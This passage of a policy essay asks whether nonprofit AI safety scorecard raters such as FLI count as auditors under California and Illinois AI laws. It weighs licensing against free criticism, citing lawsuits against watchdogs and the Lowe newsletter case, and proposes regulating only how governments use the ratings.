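California's rules probably don't apply to a nonprofit that grades companies without being asked. FLI's graders apply their own standard to mostly public documents, rather than assessing a company's internal controls for legal compliance. Auditors also normally have a client, whereas nobody hired FLI. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an early draft of AB 1405 described an auditor as somebody who assesses an AI system "on behalf of a third party", and a separate Assembly analysis of an auditing bill used the same phrase. Legislators later amended AB 1405, so a rater's lawyer should check the definition in the version that passed.

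Nonprofit status alone might not exempt a rater from registration, since the draft in the second analysis explicitly included nonprofits and academic institutions as possible auditors. Registration depends on the work a rater does. If a developer hired SaferAI to check whether its internal controls satisfied California's SB 53, SaferAI would probably have to register, although it could keep publishing its ratings of other companies.

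FLI is closer to conducting a covered audit than it may appear. The state law notes in its grading sheets cover SB 53, but graders are free to ignore them, so the grades are not findings about legal compliance. If FLI sold an insurer a report on whether OpenAI's controls met SB 53, that would look much more like a covered audit.

Whether Illinois's SB 315 covers unsolicited scorecards depends more on how it defines "auditor" than on its title or purpose. FLI groups it with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as state laws that create obligations for AI developers. Such laws reach auditors through the developers that must comply, so a rater with no developer as a client would normally fall outside them. The exception would be a law that defines an auditor only by what they examine, regardless of who requested the examination.

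California may help scorecards indirectly. On 18 September, Newsom ordered an expert study of further measures, including placing verification organizations inside leading AI companies to check the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments. The recommendations were due by 16 November. If independent bodies verified these documents, FLI's graders could rely on them more confidently without FLI needing new powers.

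### Oversight and the freedom to criticize

A law requiring raters to be licensed would make it easier to punish bad ones, but it would also give power over them to people with reasons to dislike their conclusions. The companies with the lowest grades would be the most likely to complain to the licensing body, and governments have their own interests. FLI grades companies on military work, and its panel criticized Anthropic over its reported link to an American strike, so a US agency that could revoke FLI's license would have power over a critic of the government's contractors.

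Companies and officials have already used other legal tools against organizations that publish criticism:

- In 2023, Musk's social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical research on hate speech there. X accused it of breaking the site's terms of service. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024 and wrote that it was about punishing the defendants for their speech.
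- Also in 2023, the attorney general of Texas began investigating Media Matters, a media watchdog, after it reported that X had placed advertisements beside extremist posts. Federal courts blocked his demand for documents because it was probably retaliation.
- In its subpoena to Encode, OpenAI sought to learn whether Musk was behind its critics. Encode's general counsel said that OpenAI was trying to intimidate them.

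OpenAI's request is the most awkward of the three for a defender of raters, because who funds a critic is a fair question that scorecard readers should ask too. But a rule requiring every rater to publish its funders treats them all alike, whereas a company chooses which organization to subpoena, and that organization faces legal costs. Raters that voluntarily publish their funders and conflicts of interest also leave less for a hostile lawyer to uncover.

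US law distinguishes between publishing opinions and advising a client. In 1985, the Supreme Court allowed Christopher Lowe to keep publishing investment newsletters after regulators had revoked his registration as an investment adviser, because the law on advisers exempted genuine publications and his newsletters gave general opinions, not advice tailored to individual clients. An unsolicited scorecard resembles his newsletters, while an audit for a paying developer is closer to personal advice. Companies can still sue a rater that lies about them, although a well-known company usually has to prove that the rater knew a claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth. A corrections log helps a rater show that it took errors seriously.

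The best compromise is probably to let anyone publish scorecards but regulate how governments use them. Before using one to award contracts or decide which companies to inspect, a government could require the rater to declare conflicts of interest, hear appeals and submit to outside review. The US treats credit rating agencies roughly this way. Anyone may publish an opinion about a borrower, but only agencies that register with the Securities and Exchange Commission get official recognition. A rater that lost its recognition under such a system could still criticize companies.

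Fixed costs are another reason for a light approach. If complying with a licensing law cost $100,000 a year, FLI could easily pay it, but AI Lab Watch would probably have to close, and readers would lose one of the few assessments that doesn't depend on a large organization. A rater of that size could publish a list of conflicts of interest and a dated page of corrections in a few hours per edition.
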